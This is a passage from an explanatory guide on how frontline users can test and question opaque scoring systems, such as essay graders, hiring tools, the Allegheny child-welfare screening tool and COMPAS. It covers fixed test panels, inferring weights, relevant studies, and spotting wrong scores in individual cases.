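The other product, MyInterview, transcribed the German reading as meaningless English and rated it a 73 percent match for an office job. A psychologist working with the company said the algorithm had drawn on the speaker's voice instead of the content of her answers. Curious Thing's co-founder replied that nobody had tested its system in German before. An employer who asks for an English score presumably wants it to identify people who can't answer in English, even if few real applicants would read out an encyclopaedia.

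*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes an earlier test of essay-scoring software with nonsense. In 2014, Perelman and three students built a program that turned a few keywords into long, fluent-looking gibberish. He submitted 38 of its essays to a practice website for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. The site used e-rater, software from the testing organisation ETS, to score essays from 1 to 6. Sixteen of the 38 got a 6 and none got less than a 4. Fourteen of those sixteen had between 950 and 999 words, close to the site's limit of 1,000. That count doesn't show how much length contributed to the scores, because it leaves out the lower-scoring essays. But Perelman cites ETS's own publications to show that e-rater judged an essay's development partly by the number and length of its sections.

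ETS researchers responded with a detector, described in Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. The paper showed that software could flag these essays without adverse effects on a large set of good-faith ones, but warned that students could game the scores in other ways. Perelman objects that no student could run his program during an exam, whereas students can easily memorise long words and pad their paragraphs. He adds that a newer version of e-rater still gave a 5 to about three-quarters of the 20,000 nonsense essays in one of the ETS datasets. The detector dealt with computer-generated gibberish, but the scoring formula still rewarded the features that had earned it high scores.

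The results of such tests have changed with the technology. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier work on a system built on a transformer, the type of neural network that language models also use. Pasting a second copy of an answer below the first changed its score by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale, which they treat as evidence that such systems reward length. In their own newer system, duplicating answers lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. The system also heavily penalised answers that belonged to a different question. Some padding still helped, since adding a stock sentence promising to be respectful and non-judgmental raised the average to 3.28.

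A product bought in 2026, then, may not have the faults of one from 2014. But Walsh and Ivan were testing their own company's system, which they had designed to ignore such features. Some recruitment platforms still favour generic CVs written by ChatGPT, so the old tests remain worth running.

### Keeping a fixed panel of cases

A system may change after it has passed every test. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people who worked with machine learning, mostly at start-ups and smaller organisations. A head of analytics told them that undocumented changes to suppliers' interfaces often introduced errors into the data. A director of engineering said that retraining a model on new data made its performance drop unpredictably. If such changes can surprise organisations that build or buy these systems, a frontline user is unlikely to hear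 about every update.

If the scoring system uses a language model, a change to the supplier's instructions alone may alter the scores. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) notes that small changes to the prompt's structure or the task description can shift scores substantially, as the rewording did in the cancer study.

The user can catch silent updates by scoring a fixed panel of invented cases every month and comparing the results. The cases should cover the whole range of scores, with a few close to any threshold that triggers action. If an update changes the scores of one case in five, a panel of ten cases would miss it 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), and a panel of 20 about 1 percent. If the update changes one case in ten, a panel of 20 would miss it 12 percent of the time. When scores vary between identical runs, the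 user needs to run each case several times a month to distinguish an update from ordinary variation.

Panel scores can also change because time passes. An invented child with a fixed date of birth gets older, and a count of referrals in the past 90 days falls as the invented referrals drop out of that period. The user can prevent this by moving every date in the panel forward before each run by the number of days since the last one. If scores still change, the system has probably changed, though the panel can't show whether the new version is better or worse.

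### When an unchanged case moves

Suppose a caseworker has a test copy of a referral that draws on the live databases. It scores 9 on Monday and 14 on Thursday, although the caseworker has changed nothing. The table lists four possible causes and, for each, a run that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Possible cause | What to run | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The score has a random element | The same case ten times in a few minutes | The ten scores differ |
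| The supplier has installed a new version | The fixed panel | Several panel cases have moved |
| Someone has re-coded a person's role, for example from "other adult" to "parent" | The case with Monday's roles restored | The score returns to 9 |
| A linked database has changed | The case with Monday's linked records restored, if the test environment allows it | The score returns to 9 |

The caseworker should check for randomness first, because a random score would confuse all the other comparisons. Suppose ten quick reruns all give 14. If the system had been switching between 9 and 14 with equal probability, ten 14s in a row would happen only once in 1,024 attempts. A less frequent fault remains possible, since ten clean runs still allow a failure rate of up to 26 percent. (The rule of three would give 30 percent, because it is only approximate for so few runs.)

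The caseworker then runs the panel, and all 20 cases have kept their scores, which makes a new version unlikely. Monday's log lists the child's grandmother as "other adult", but the current screen lists her as "parent". The caseworker restores the old role in the test copy, and the score drops back to 9. If it had stayed at 14, a database change would have been the main remaining explanation. The caseworker would then have needed the linked records from both days, which often only the technical staff can retrieve. A user who has only two totals to compare, like the Allegheny supervisor whose case went from 14 to 7, can't narrow down the cause this way.

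### Deciding what to test

Several of the practitioners Hopkins and Booth interviewed thought that examining an opaque model's inputs and outputs was enough to understand it. They were mostly people who build or manage such systems. Clinicians given a tool built for this had more difficulty.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) studied 11 physicians and three medical students as they used a model that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into four types. An editing tool let them stretch, compress, amplify or dampen any part of the trace and see how the result changed. Ten of the 14 used it to test a specific expectation. Others couldn't think of anything to test, and some found the space of possible hypotheses "too open-ended". The medical students in particular often felt they didn't know enough to choose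 a test.

Some participants altered a beat in a way that should have made it look more abnormal, but the model's output moved towards "normal", and they didn't know how to interpret this. The model had been trained on few examples of some abnormal types and had learned them poorly. The participants did not think of this possibility until the researchers explained it after the session.

A successful prediction could also mislead. One physician doubted the model's verdict of "ventricular ectopic" (an extra beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart) because the trace looked almost normal. The physician thought the model was responding to the narrowness of the beat and predicted that stretching it would change the result to normal. It did, and the physician became more confident in the original verdict, although the test showed only that the model responded to width. Another participant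 described ventricular ectopic beats as having a broad spike, which is the textbook view. The two may have meant different parts of the trace, but the first physician may also have confirmed a mistaken idea.

The editor had no measurable benefit when the model was wrong. Participants who could see similar past heartbeats agreed with 48 percent of the model's incorrect predictions, and with 50 percent when they also had the editor. Each person saw only four incorrect predictions in each condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

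A ready-made list of probes might make the testing less open-ended. Experienced staff could agree on a few changes that should not affect the score, a few that should, and one absurd case. A new recruiter or caseworker could then run the list without inventing a hypothesis.

### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

If the inputs really were the same, or the expected relation should hold, a failed test proves the system has a defect. How much the defect matters depends on its size. The tiny changes in Humantic AI's back-to-back runs would rarely affect a hiring decision, but a 30-point jump caused by file format easily could.

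Instability limits how accurate a score can be. Under classical test theory, the statistics behind much educational and psychological testing, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its correlation with an equally good version of itself. Crystal's "dominance" scores from CVs and from LinkedIn profiles had a correlation of 0.233. If the two sources are equally good, neither score can correlate above about 0.48 with how dominant the applicants really are or how well they later do the job.

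A perfect result on a repeat test puts this limit at 1, which rules nothing out. A screen that showed 12 for every family would pass every repeat test, and its score would also stay the same when spelling changed and on the monthly panel. Adding a serious allegation or a new referral would reveal the problem, because the score would not change. But a system that only counted past referrals would respond correctly to a new referral, and could still rank a child in immediate danger below one whose family has many past referrals.

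## Working out which factors drive the score

A recruiter who has checked that a longer work history raises a candidate's score still doesn't know whether it adds one point or twenty. The size of the effect matters when the recruiter is deciding whether a low score reflects something serious or trivial. To measure it, the recruiter has to run cases that differ in known ways through the system and infer the formula from the scores.

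### When a few runs are enough

The easiest system to work out is a plain weighted sum. The formula starts from a baseline, adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each fact, and displays the exact total, with no randomness. With k facts, the user must find k + 1 numbers, which are the baseline and the k weights. Each run gives one equation, so the user can recover the whole formula from k + 1 well-chosen runs.

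Suppose a lender's score depends on three yes/no facts. A loan officer enters an invented applicant with "no" for all three, then changes one fact at a time to "yes".

| Missed a payment | Owns a home | Customer for ten years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 60 |
| yes | no | no | 48 |
| no | yes | no | 68 |
| no | no | yes | 65 |

The baseline is 60 and the weights are −12, +8 and +5. The officer can now predict the score of any of the eight possible applicants, including the four who were never run. An applicant with all three facts should score 60 − 12 + 8 + 5 = 61. It is worth running that applicant too, because the first four scores will fit some weighted sum of the three facts whatever the real formula is, and only a further run can show that the sum is wrong.

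The runs also have to differ enough to separate the effect of each factor. If home ownership and being a long-standing customer had always been switched on together, the officer could have worked out that the two add 13 points in total, but not how many points each adds.

By this arithmetic, 127 runs would recover the baseline and all 126 weights in the second version of the AFST. Someone who could set every input might do this in two days, but the call screeners can't set them all. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) explains that one click generates the score, using data the county links from 21 sources. The screener enters the people and the allegation, and the databases supply nearly everything else.

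A user needs more runs to test an input such as age or income than to test a yes/no fact. Two ages are enough only if every extra year changes the score by the same amount, and a user who doesn't know whether it does has to try several.

Randomness in the scores makes this work take much longer. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (2 × √2), which could easily hide a weight of three. To measure one weight to within a point with 95 percent confidence, the user would need about 31 runs with the fact and 31 without it.

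### Facts that matter only in combination

In a plain weighted sum, a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by the same 12 points. In many other formulas, its effect can depend on other factors, which statisticians call an interaction. A missed payment might lower a new customer's score a lot and a long-standing customer's hardly at all.

If any combination of facts can have its own effect on the score, the only sure method is to try every combination. Twenty yes/no facts give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different profiles. Testing one profile a minute, day and night, would take almost two years.

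Changing one fact at a time is much quicker but can miss what matters, even in a very short formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, print a rule that predicts a new arrest for three groups:

- men aged 19 or 20
- anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

They offer the rule as an example of a model that people can read and criticise, and don't recommend using it. Someone who can't read the rule has to test it from outside, and might start with a 30-year-old woman with no prior offences, for whom it predicts no arrest. Changing only her sex doesn't change the prediction, and neither does changing only her age to 20. Giving her four prior offences does. The tester could conclude that only prior offences count, although the rule predicts an arrest for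 every 20-year-old man.

A tester who had started with a 30-year-old man would have discovered the effect of age at once. The easiest way to avoid missing such effects is therefore to repeat each change on several very different starting cases. If changing a fact moves the score by the same amount in all of them, it is reasonable to guess that the score is a weighted sum. If the amounts differ, the user should test pairs of the facts they suspect of interacting. Testing every pair of twenty facts takes 211 runs (one baseline, 20 single changes and 190 pairs), which is feasible with a test copy of the system but not during a phone call. Even then, the user would miss a fact that matters only when two others are present.

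A fact can change the score by different amounts in different cases even if the formula contains no interaction. The first version of the AFST used logistic regression, which adds up its weights on a scale called log-odds and then converts the total to a probability. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If one fact doubles the odds, it raises a 1 percent risk to about 2 percent but a 40 percent risk to 57 percent. The fact has the same weight in both cases, but a user watching the percentages would think it mattered far more in the second.

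If the screen shows a probability p, the user can undo the conversion by calculating ln(p / (1 − p)). Both changes are then about 0.69, and the k + 1 method works again. If the screen shows only a score from 1 to 20, the user can't do this calculation because they don't have p.

### When the screen shows only the highest score

The AFST's original version gave each child on a referral two scores from 1 to 20. One ranked the risk that a court would place the child in care within two years if the county investigated, and the other ranked the risk of a new referral within two years if it did not. The screener saw only the highest of all the children's scores.

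Suppose a screener with a test copy of the tool wants to know whether earlier referrals affect the score. The screener takes a family with two children, A and B, and adds an earlier referral that named only child B.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Child A, placement score | 9 | 9 |
| Child A, new-referral score | 15 | 15 |
| Child B, placement score | 11 | 14 |
| Child B, new-referral score | 8 | 10 |
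| **Score on the screen** | **15** | **15** |

Both of child B's scores went up, one by three bands, but the screen still shows 15. The screener sees two identical numbers and wrongly concludes that the tool ignores earlier referrals. If a bigger change raised child B's placement score from 11 to 17, the screen would go from 15 to 17, and the screener would record a two-point effect instead of a six-point one.

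To test child B alone, a screener would have to take child A off the referral, which also changes how many other children are in the home. That number was itself an input, so the screener would be changing two things at once.

The screener also usually couldn't tell which of the two models had produced the number. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the tool labelled a referral a "mandatory" investigation when any child's placement score was 18 or more, so a displayed 19 without the label must have come from the new-referral model. Displayed scores below 18 gave no clue to which model had produced them.

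The difference mattered because one event was much more common than the other. In the county's records from 2010 to 2014, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that 49 percent of referred children were referred again within two years and 9 percent were placed in care. A score of 15 presumably meant a much more likely but usually less serious event when it came from the new-referral model than when it came from the placement model.

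In later versions of the AFST, one child's score can still hide a change in another's. The Colorado tool that Grimon and Mills studied also listed each child's score, so a worker there could have seen such a change.

### Measuring a weight through the bands

Rounding causes similar mistakes. Suppose each displayed band covers ten points of an underlying total, and one fact adds four. The band changes only when the case is within four points of the next one, which is true of about four cases in ten. A user who tries the fact on a single case will wrongly conclude that it is worth either a whole band or nothing.

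Making the same change to many different cases helps users estimate how much a fact affects the score. If the band moves in eight cases out of 20, the fact shifts the score by about 0.4 of a band on average. With only 20 cases, the estimate is rough, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6.

If one input can take many values, a user can measure other inputs against it. Say a lender's screen shows only a grade from A to E. The loan officer takes an invented applicant with no missed payments and raises the income in steps of \$500 until the grade changes from C to B, which happens at \$31,000. With one missed payment, the change comes at \$34,500. A missed payment therefore affects the score as much as losing \$3,500 of income, give or take \$500. The officer still doesn't know how many points either is worth, but can now compare the two, which is often more useful. This method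 also works with log-odds, because it compares two applicants at the same place on the scale. It assumes that income and missed payments don't interact.

Bands can also differ in width. In the Colorado tool, they average about one percentage point wide up to a score of 15 and are much wider above that, so a fact that adds two percentage points of risk could raise a low score by two bands but leave a high score unchanged. If the formula works in log-odds, the same fact will add more percentage points to a high risk than to a low one, which partly offsets the difference in band width.

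### Facts that go together and facts nobody sees

Most frontline users learn from the cases they happen to meet, and in real cases facts tend to occur together. Suppose every family with three earlier referrals has also received three earlier services. A formula that gives two points per referral and nothing for services will score these families the same as one that gives one point for each referral and each service. Seeing thousands of them would not help a user tell which formula the system uses. A single family with three referrals and no services would help, because it scores six points under the first formula and three under the second. Unusual cases are therefore worth noting, and a user who can run invented cases should create some unusual ones.

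Users can't separate the effects of some inputs, even in an invented case. The AFST's inputs include counts of events over different periods, so a referral last week may add to both the 90-day and 180-day counts, and the user can measure only the combined effect. That may be enough for a screener, who usually needs to know how much another recent referral matters. Similarly, taking a relative off a referral, as some Allegheny workers did, shows only that person's total effect.

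Unseen inputs are harder to deal with, because the user may not realise that they have changed. Pennsylvania requires Allegheny County to delete old reports after a set time, which the county gives as one year and 120 days for an unfounded report. The tool can't use a deleted report, but an experienced screener may well remember it. The county also acknowledges that one person sometimes has two identity numbers in its systems, and the score may then leave out whatever is stored under the second. Either problem could help explain why, as one screener noticed, a long family history does not always bring a high score. A user who estimated the weight of past referrals from such families' scores would put it too low.

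### How far specialists got with COMPAS

The best-known attempt to work out a secret score from the outside concerns COMPAS, a set of risk scores owned by Northpointe (now equivant) that American courts use in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. COMPAS computes a raw number for each defendant and converts it to a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. It scores the risk of reoffending in general and the risk of violent reoffending separately.

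Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover the COMPAS formulas from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They couldn't run COMPAS themselves, but they had far more information than a frontline user normally has, including the raw numbers behind the 1 to 10 scores, public criminal records, and the company's guide for practitioners. According to the guide, the violent score is a weighted sum of five factors: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work problems, and past failures to comply with court orders and supervision. The guide doesn't give the weights, only that older ages lower the score and the other three factors raise it.

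The researchers started with age. If only the two ages can lower the score, then the lowest possible score at any given age belongs to someone whose first arrest was the current one and who has no other risk factors. The scores of such people show the effect of age alone. The researchers plotted everyone's raw score against age and examined the bottom edge of the cloud of points. The edge was curved, whereas a formula that subtracted a fixed amount per year would have produced a straight one.

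The curve for each score was fitted to about 100 people. The general score fell by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.033 a year from then until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The violent score fell by 0.205 a year until nearly 22, and by only 0.026 a year after 48. An extra year of age therefore lowers a 20-year-old's violent score about eight times as much as a 60-year-old's. Anyone who measured the effect of age in young defendants and assumed it stayed the same would greatly overestimate it for older ones.

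The method depends on assumptions that nobody outside the company can fully check, and the researchers wrote that their hypotheses "cannot be verified". They had to assume that the formula adds up its parts, that nothing but age lowers the score, and that at most ages their data included someone with the lowest possible risk on every other factor. They could only partly check the last assumption because their data lacked the 12 questionnaire items on education and work and the 10 on drug use.

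The researchers could not work out how criminal history affected the scores. They subtracted the age curve and tried to predict what was left from defendants' past offences, using several flexible machine-learning methods, but the predictions were poor. They couldn't tell from the scores alone whether this was because COMPAS gives little weight to criminal history, the county calculated the inputs differently, the records contained errors, or the missing questionnaire answers accounted for most of the remainder.

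### The dispute over the reconstruction

Northpointe's representatives replied that the researchers had mistaken an informal description for a technical one. They said the guide was for practitioners and did not cover how the formula transforms its variables. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the "informal description" was an equation, and that other readers would probably take it literally too. The company's reply mostly supports the researchers on the substance, since it suggests that COMPAS does transform age in some way before using it.

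The company's objection about criminal history was stronger. It said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When the researchers repeated the analysis with arrests, the bottom edge of the plot became somewhat clearer, and they accepted that cleaner records might reveal the effect of criminal history. Their original finding of a weak link is therefore unproven.

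The two sides also disagreed about how many inputs COMPAS has. Rudin and colleagues had described it as using up to 137 variables. The company, equivant, had objected to that number in 2018, when another research team used it. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* said that most of the 137 items assess what help a defendant needs and do not affect the risk score. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 of them. Specialists with access to the company's guide had given a misleading impression of even the number of inputs.

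An earlier analysis of the same defendants shows how an incorrect guess about one factor can distort the apparent effect of another. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants got higher COMPAS scores than others with similar criminal records, even after allowing for age and sex. It had sorted people into three broad age groups. Rudin and colleagues argue that this was too crude, especially for young people, whose scores change fastest with age. If Black defendants tended to be younger within each group, some of the effect of age would have looked like an effect of race.

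Adding race hardly improved their predictions once they used their own age curve. In their best model of the general score, it reduced the typical error from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. That is plausible, but they were missing many of the inputs to COMPAS, the same weakness they identified in ProPublica's analysis.

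Someone who can run the system can test invented cases, which these researchers could not do. A clerk with a test copy of COMPAS could enter a defendant with no risk factors, change the age one year at a time from 18 to 70, and see how the score varies with age in 53 runs. The clerk wouldn't need to assume that the records contained such a defendant. But the clerk would probably see only the score from 1 to 10, so the runs would show only the ages at which that score changed. Asking might also be quicker, because Northpointe says that every agency using its instruments already has full access to the variables and the scoring process.

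### How well untrained people do it

Two experiments have measured how much lay people can work out by trying inputs or studying examples. The first, *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), showed 199 people recruited online a model for admitting students to a master's programme. The model added up 15 weighted attributes, such as grades and test scores, and converted the total into one of four decisions, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

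Some participants could adjust an applicant's attributes and watch the decision change, while others could only look at fixed examples. Half of each group also saw a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

Everyone then took a 12-question quiz. Some questions asked which decision the model would make, or which of two improvements would help an applicant more. In others, the researchers hid the attributes' names. This was sensible because people could guess that better grades help without understanding the model.

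In the researchers' main comparison, people with adjustable inputs answered 2.06 more questions correctly than people with fixed displays and took 4.75 minutes longer. That comparison appears to count the control group among the people with fixed displays. In the results for the separate groups, the gain is smaller, at 1.5 to 1.8 questions, and the extra time is a little over four minutes.

Participants who could change the inputs but had no chart were the most like users of an opaque system. They averaged 6.9 correct answers out of 12, compared with 4.6 in the control group and 7.5 among those who also had the chart. Even with free experimentation, people got about five of the twelve questions wrong on a model with no randomness, interactions or hidden inputs. Sixteen runs would have been enough to solve the model completely if the screen had shown the exact total, but each run showed only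 one of four possible decisions.

Trust in the model was about the same in every group. Some participants objected to a machine making such decisions at all, and learning more about the model's weights would not have addressed that objection. Participants who could adjust the inputs rated their understanding of the model half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment on what makes some algorithms easier to predict than others. They assigned each of 1,250 people one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Participants first studied a ranked feed without being told the ranking rule. They then practised guessing which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each guess whether they were right. Finally, they took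 a test without feedback.

The researchers expected people to do well only if the rule met three conditions: it used an idea that comes readily to mind, it amounted to a single idea, and the algorithm applied that idea much as a person would. Five of the 25 algorithms met all three. People predicted those five correctly 85 percent of the time and the other 20 correctly 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Their accuracy was 79.6 percent on the hardest of the five and 61.6 percent on the easiest of the other 20.

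An algorithm's technical simplicity made little difference to how predictable it was. One of the predictable algorithms used a large language model to rate the quality of the writing, which takes a great deal of computation. One of the unpredictable ones ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation, a rule that is easy to check by hand but that hardly anyone thinks of.

Most risk scores probably wouldn't meet these conditions. A sum of more than 100 administrative records doesn't represent a single idea, and a screener can't see many of the records. A language model that rates how clearly a job applicant writes might do better, if its ratings match the recruiter's idea of clear writing. Expertise could also help. Popowski and colleagues suggest that a physician might see a cluster of symptoms as one disorder, while a layperson sees a list of separate symptoms.

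### Right predictions from wrong theories

Some participants who predicted well had the wrong theory of how their algorithm worked. One explained that she put the post with fewer words on top, and she was right 87 percent of the time, but her algorithm used a ratio of likes, reposts and views. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns made near-perfect predictions by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old. Altogether, 8 percent of participants were right at least 80 percent of the time with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule.

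They succeeded because the features were correlated in that set of posts. Ranking by likes gave the same answer as ranking by replies, reposts or views in every pair the researchers compared. Ranking by writing quality agreed with ranking by lack of toxicity 85 percent of the time. A theory that relies on such correlations works only while they hold. If the next batch had included old posts full of "I" and "me", the two people who relied on the date would have started to fail without knowing why.

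Most wrong theories did worse than that, and people whose theory was completely wrong averaged 55 percent. They also tended to settle on the most visible factors. When the algorithm did not use likes, views or other signs of popularity, 44 percent of participants still believed that it did. More than 50 people described adding factors when a practice question contradicted their first idea, usually without explaining how the factors combined. A belief like "it's something to do with views, the date and whether it mentions Trump" is nearly impossible to disprove, because almost any result fits it. Writing down a prediction before each run guards against this only if the prediction is specific, such as "this will raise the score by three".

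### From the experiments to the job

Neither experiment closely resembled work at a hotline or a bank. Both took about 20 minutes and gave people cleaner evidence than they would get from a real system. Cheng and colleagues let participants see all 15 inputs. Popowski and colleagues asked people to compare posts that the algorithm had ranked very high with posts it had ranked very low. A caseworker more often has the harder task of working out why one family scored 12 and another 14, so the 85 percent is probably too high for frontline work, even where a rule is familiar and unified.

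On the other hand, a call screener may see hundreds of scores a year, knows the subject well, and can discuss odd results with colleagues. We can infer little about what a screener could learn from a study in which people spent twenty minutes with an unfamiliar feed. Popowski and colleagues also kept each algorithm fixed, whereas the AFST changed and left some experienced workers with outdated beliefs. They tested only social media feeds, and they call for the work to be repeated in other areas, including hiring and insurance.

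Most frontline users can realistically aim for a short list of the factors that move the score a lot, those that move it a little, and those that seemed to do nothing in the cases they tried. The list should include the starting cases, because a factor that did nothing for one family may matter a lot for another.

### A predictable score can still be wrong

A user can predict every score exactly without knowing whether the scores are right. For example, a lender's formula might take 20 points off the score of every applicant from one town for no good reason. A loan officer who discovered this could predict those applicants' scores perfectly, even though all of them would be too low.

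The two experiments measured only how well participants could predict an algorithm's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues trained their admissions model on 100 invented applicants, whom two of the researchers had sorted into the four categories by judgement. A participant who got all 12 questions right had learned to predict a model of those two people's opinions. The quiz could not show whether the accepted students would have done well on the course. Popowski and colleagues say that recognising an algorithm's errors is a different task from predicting its behaviour, and that they would need to extend their theory to cover it.

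Knowing the formula still lets a reader question a weight that looks unreasonable. But *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, an invited commentary on the COMPAS reconstruction, argues that a simple, public formula is not enough to establish that a score is fit for its purpose. The commentary praises the reconstruction but notes that risk is only one part of a court's decision, and no equation combines it with the other parts.

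A court clerk who knew the exact curve COMPAS uses to relate age to risk could predict the age part of every defendant's score. But Rudin and colleagues note that the relationship between age and crime has changed dramatically in many parts of the United States, so a formula in which risk always falls with age may no longer be correct there. To check whether the curve is still right, the clerk would need to know which defendants went on to commit crimes.

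## Spotting a wrong score in a single case

Users can spot some wrong scores the day they appear, even when the predicted outcome, such as reoffending, may not be known for years. The software may have used incorrect inputs, or it may have calculated the score correctly but without a decisive fact, such as an injury a caller has just reported.

### A procedure for one case

Users should form a judgment before seeing the score, because it is hard to work out afterwards what they would have thought without it. Allegheny's screeners already work in this order. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how a screener gathers the facts, assesses the danger to the child and makes a recommendation before running the tool. The screener's supervisor, who makes the final decision, receives the report with the score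 already in it and so can't judge the case without it first. It also helps to write down an expected score with the decision, for example "investigate, expect 15 to 18".

The next step is to check the inputs against the file. An opaque system doesn't list them, so the user can start with the few factors that seem to affect the score most. If the file shows six past referrals and the score is 4, some of that history may be missing from the calculation.

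A surprising score has usually been calculated correctly. Suppose the software miscalculates five scores in every hundred, and an attentive user is surprised by four of those five and by 19 of the 95 correct scores. Only four of the 23 surprising scores, or 17 percent, are miscalculated, and one miscalculated score goes unnoticed. Surprise is therefore a good reason to check the inputs before deciding whether to override the score.

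The user then looks for relevant facts that the system cannot take into account. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues watched a screener handle a referral that a judge had ordered after a child's probation hearing. The family had several earlier referrals and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the tool gave a score of 20. The screener wanted to close the referral because the child was already in custody and an investigation would do no good. Another screener described a family that investigators had just visited and found to be coping well. An anonymous caller then repeated the allegation, and the tool rated the family high-risk again.

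A screener can easily count a fact twice at this step. In a third case, a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and the tool recommended closing the referral. The screener decided to override the recommendation because the allegation was serious and an earlier report had said the same thing. The score probably already reflected the earlier report, so only the details of the new allegation were a reason to depart from it.

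If the screen shows a probability, users can convert it to odds to estimate roughly how far a missing fact should move it. In the Colorado tool, a score of 15 stood for a 14 percent chance of removal, which is odds of 0.14 / 0.86, or about 0.16. Suppose the new fact is three times as common among children who are later removed as among otherwise similar children who are not. The odds triple to about 0.49, and the chance rises to 33 percent. Caseworkers rarely know such ratios and have to estimate them. A fact equally common in both groups should not change the estimate, however alarming it sounds. The case of the child in custody is different because custody mainly affects whether a visit would help.

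Finally, the user decides and records why. A note such as "Score 6, expected at least 15, file shows five referrals since March" is more useful than "score seems low" because technical staff can check the details. Several such notes would suggest a common cause. The user should record the expected score even when it agrees with the actual one, since the Douglas County teams never questioned a score that matched their own view.

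### The missing histories in Allegheny

Errors in the AFST gave researchers an unusual chance to see what users do with wrong scores. For a long time after the tool's launch in August 2016, the software that fetched a family's records during a call sometimes returned zero when the database held a positive count or a "yes". The AFST could therefore score a parent with several past referrals as if they had none. Other inputs differed from later recalculations because people's roles changed as a case developed. For example, a different adult might become the alleged perpetrator.

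*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the displayed scores were about one point too low on average. Some were too high, perhaps because an input that should have lowered the score had been set to zero. The screeners did not know about the fault, though they could open the databases that held the correct records. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 2019, but Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues treat the scores shown after December 2017 as correct.

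In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the fault. They compared the score each worker saw with the score the model gave when the county later ran it on corrected inputs. They excluded referrals that the law required the county to investigate and those on families already under investigation. This left 27,575 child-referrals from 11,802 referrals. In most cases the two scores were the same or very close.

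Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a referral that the tool had labelled a mandatory investigation. They investigated 66 percent of the referrals with this label, and 57 percent of those labelled this way by mistake.

The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. The investigation rate for referrals that should have had the mandatory label was about the same whatever score workers saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

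The investigators' findings suggest that these decisions were sensible. When workers investigated an underestimated referral in the 11 to 15 range, the agency offered the family services more than half the time, compared with 15 percent of the time for other investigated referrals in that range. This check isn't entirely independent, because the agency's own staff decided who needed services and could presumably see the same family history.

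### Good decisions without a diagnosis

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers seemed able to identify cases where the tool underestimated the risk. But workers could have produced the same data without noticing anything wrong with the score. A hypothetical screener who never looks at the score might read every file and investigate 60 percent of families with a long history and 30 percent of the rest. Among families with a displayed score of 13, those whose score should have been 18 would mostly have a long history, because the fault kept that history out of the formula. The screener would therefore investigate about 60 percent of the underestimated families and 30 percent of the others, close to the published result.

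The real screeners paid some attention to the tool. Before the launch, workers investigated 58 percent of the referrals that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool. But workers investigated these referrals about as often when the fault had removed the label, so the label can't easily explain the whole rise. Either something else changed around the same time, or the referrals that lost the label were unusually serious in other ways.

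The study does establish that a wrong score did not override what workers learned from the call and the records. This protected the county whether or not anyone understood the fault. To diagnose it, a worker would have had to realise that the software was losing family history, but the screeners worked with the faulty scores for more than a year without knowing this.

Screeners would have had difficulty detecting the fault by comparing their own guesses with the displayed scores. Suppose a screener's guesses vary around the displayed score with a standard deviation of five points, and the fault lowers scores by one point on average. The screener would need about 100 written guesses to distinguish a one-point difference from chance (5 / √100 = 0.5, so one point is two standard errors). Even then, the screener would probably conclude that they had been overestimating the weight of family history.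 The fault seems to have been there from the start, so nobody had earlier, correct scores for comparison.

Workers had a better chance of spotting a wrong score in an individual case, since a very low score for a family with a long record is hard to miss. But they had little idea how much each factor counted, so they could easily explain such a score away by assuming that the tool gave little weight to that kind of history.

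De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool displayed none of its inputs, and that workers might have detected the fault if it had. A line reading "past referrals: 0" beside a file that lists five would be hard to overlook. They also raise the opposite possibility, that workers would have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. Displaying the inputs would then have removed the check that limited the damage. The study cannot show which would have happened.

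### Scores that are too high

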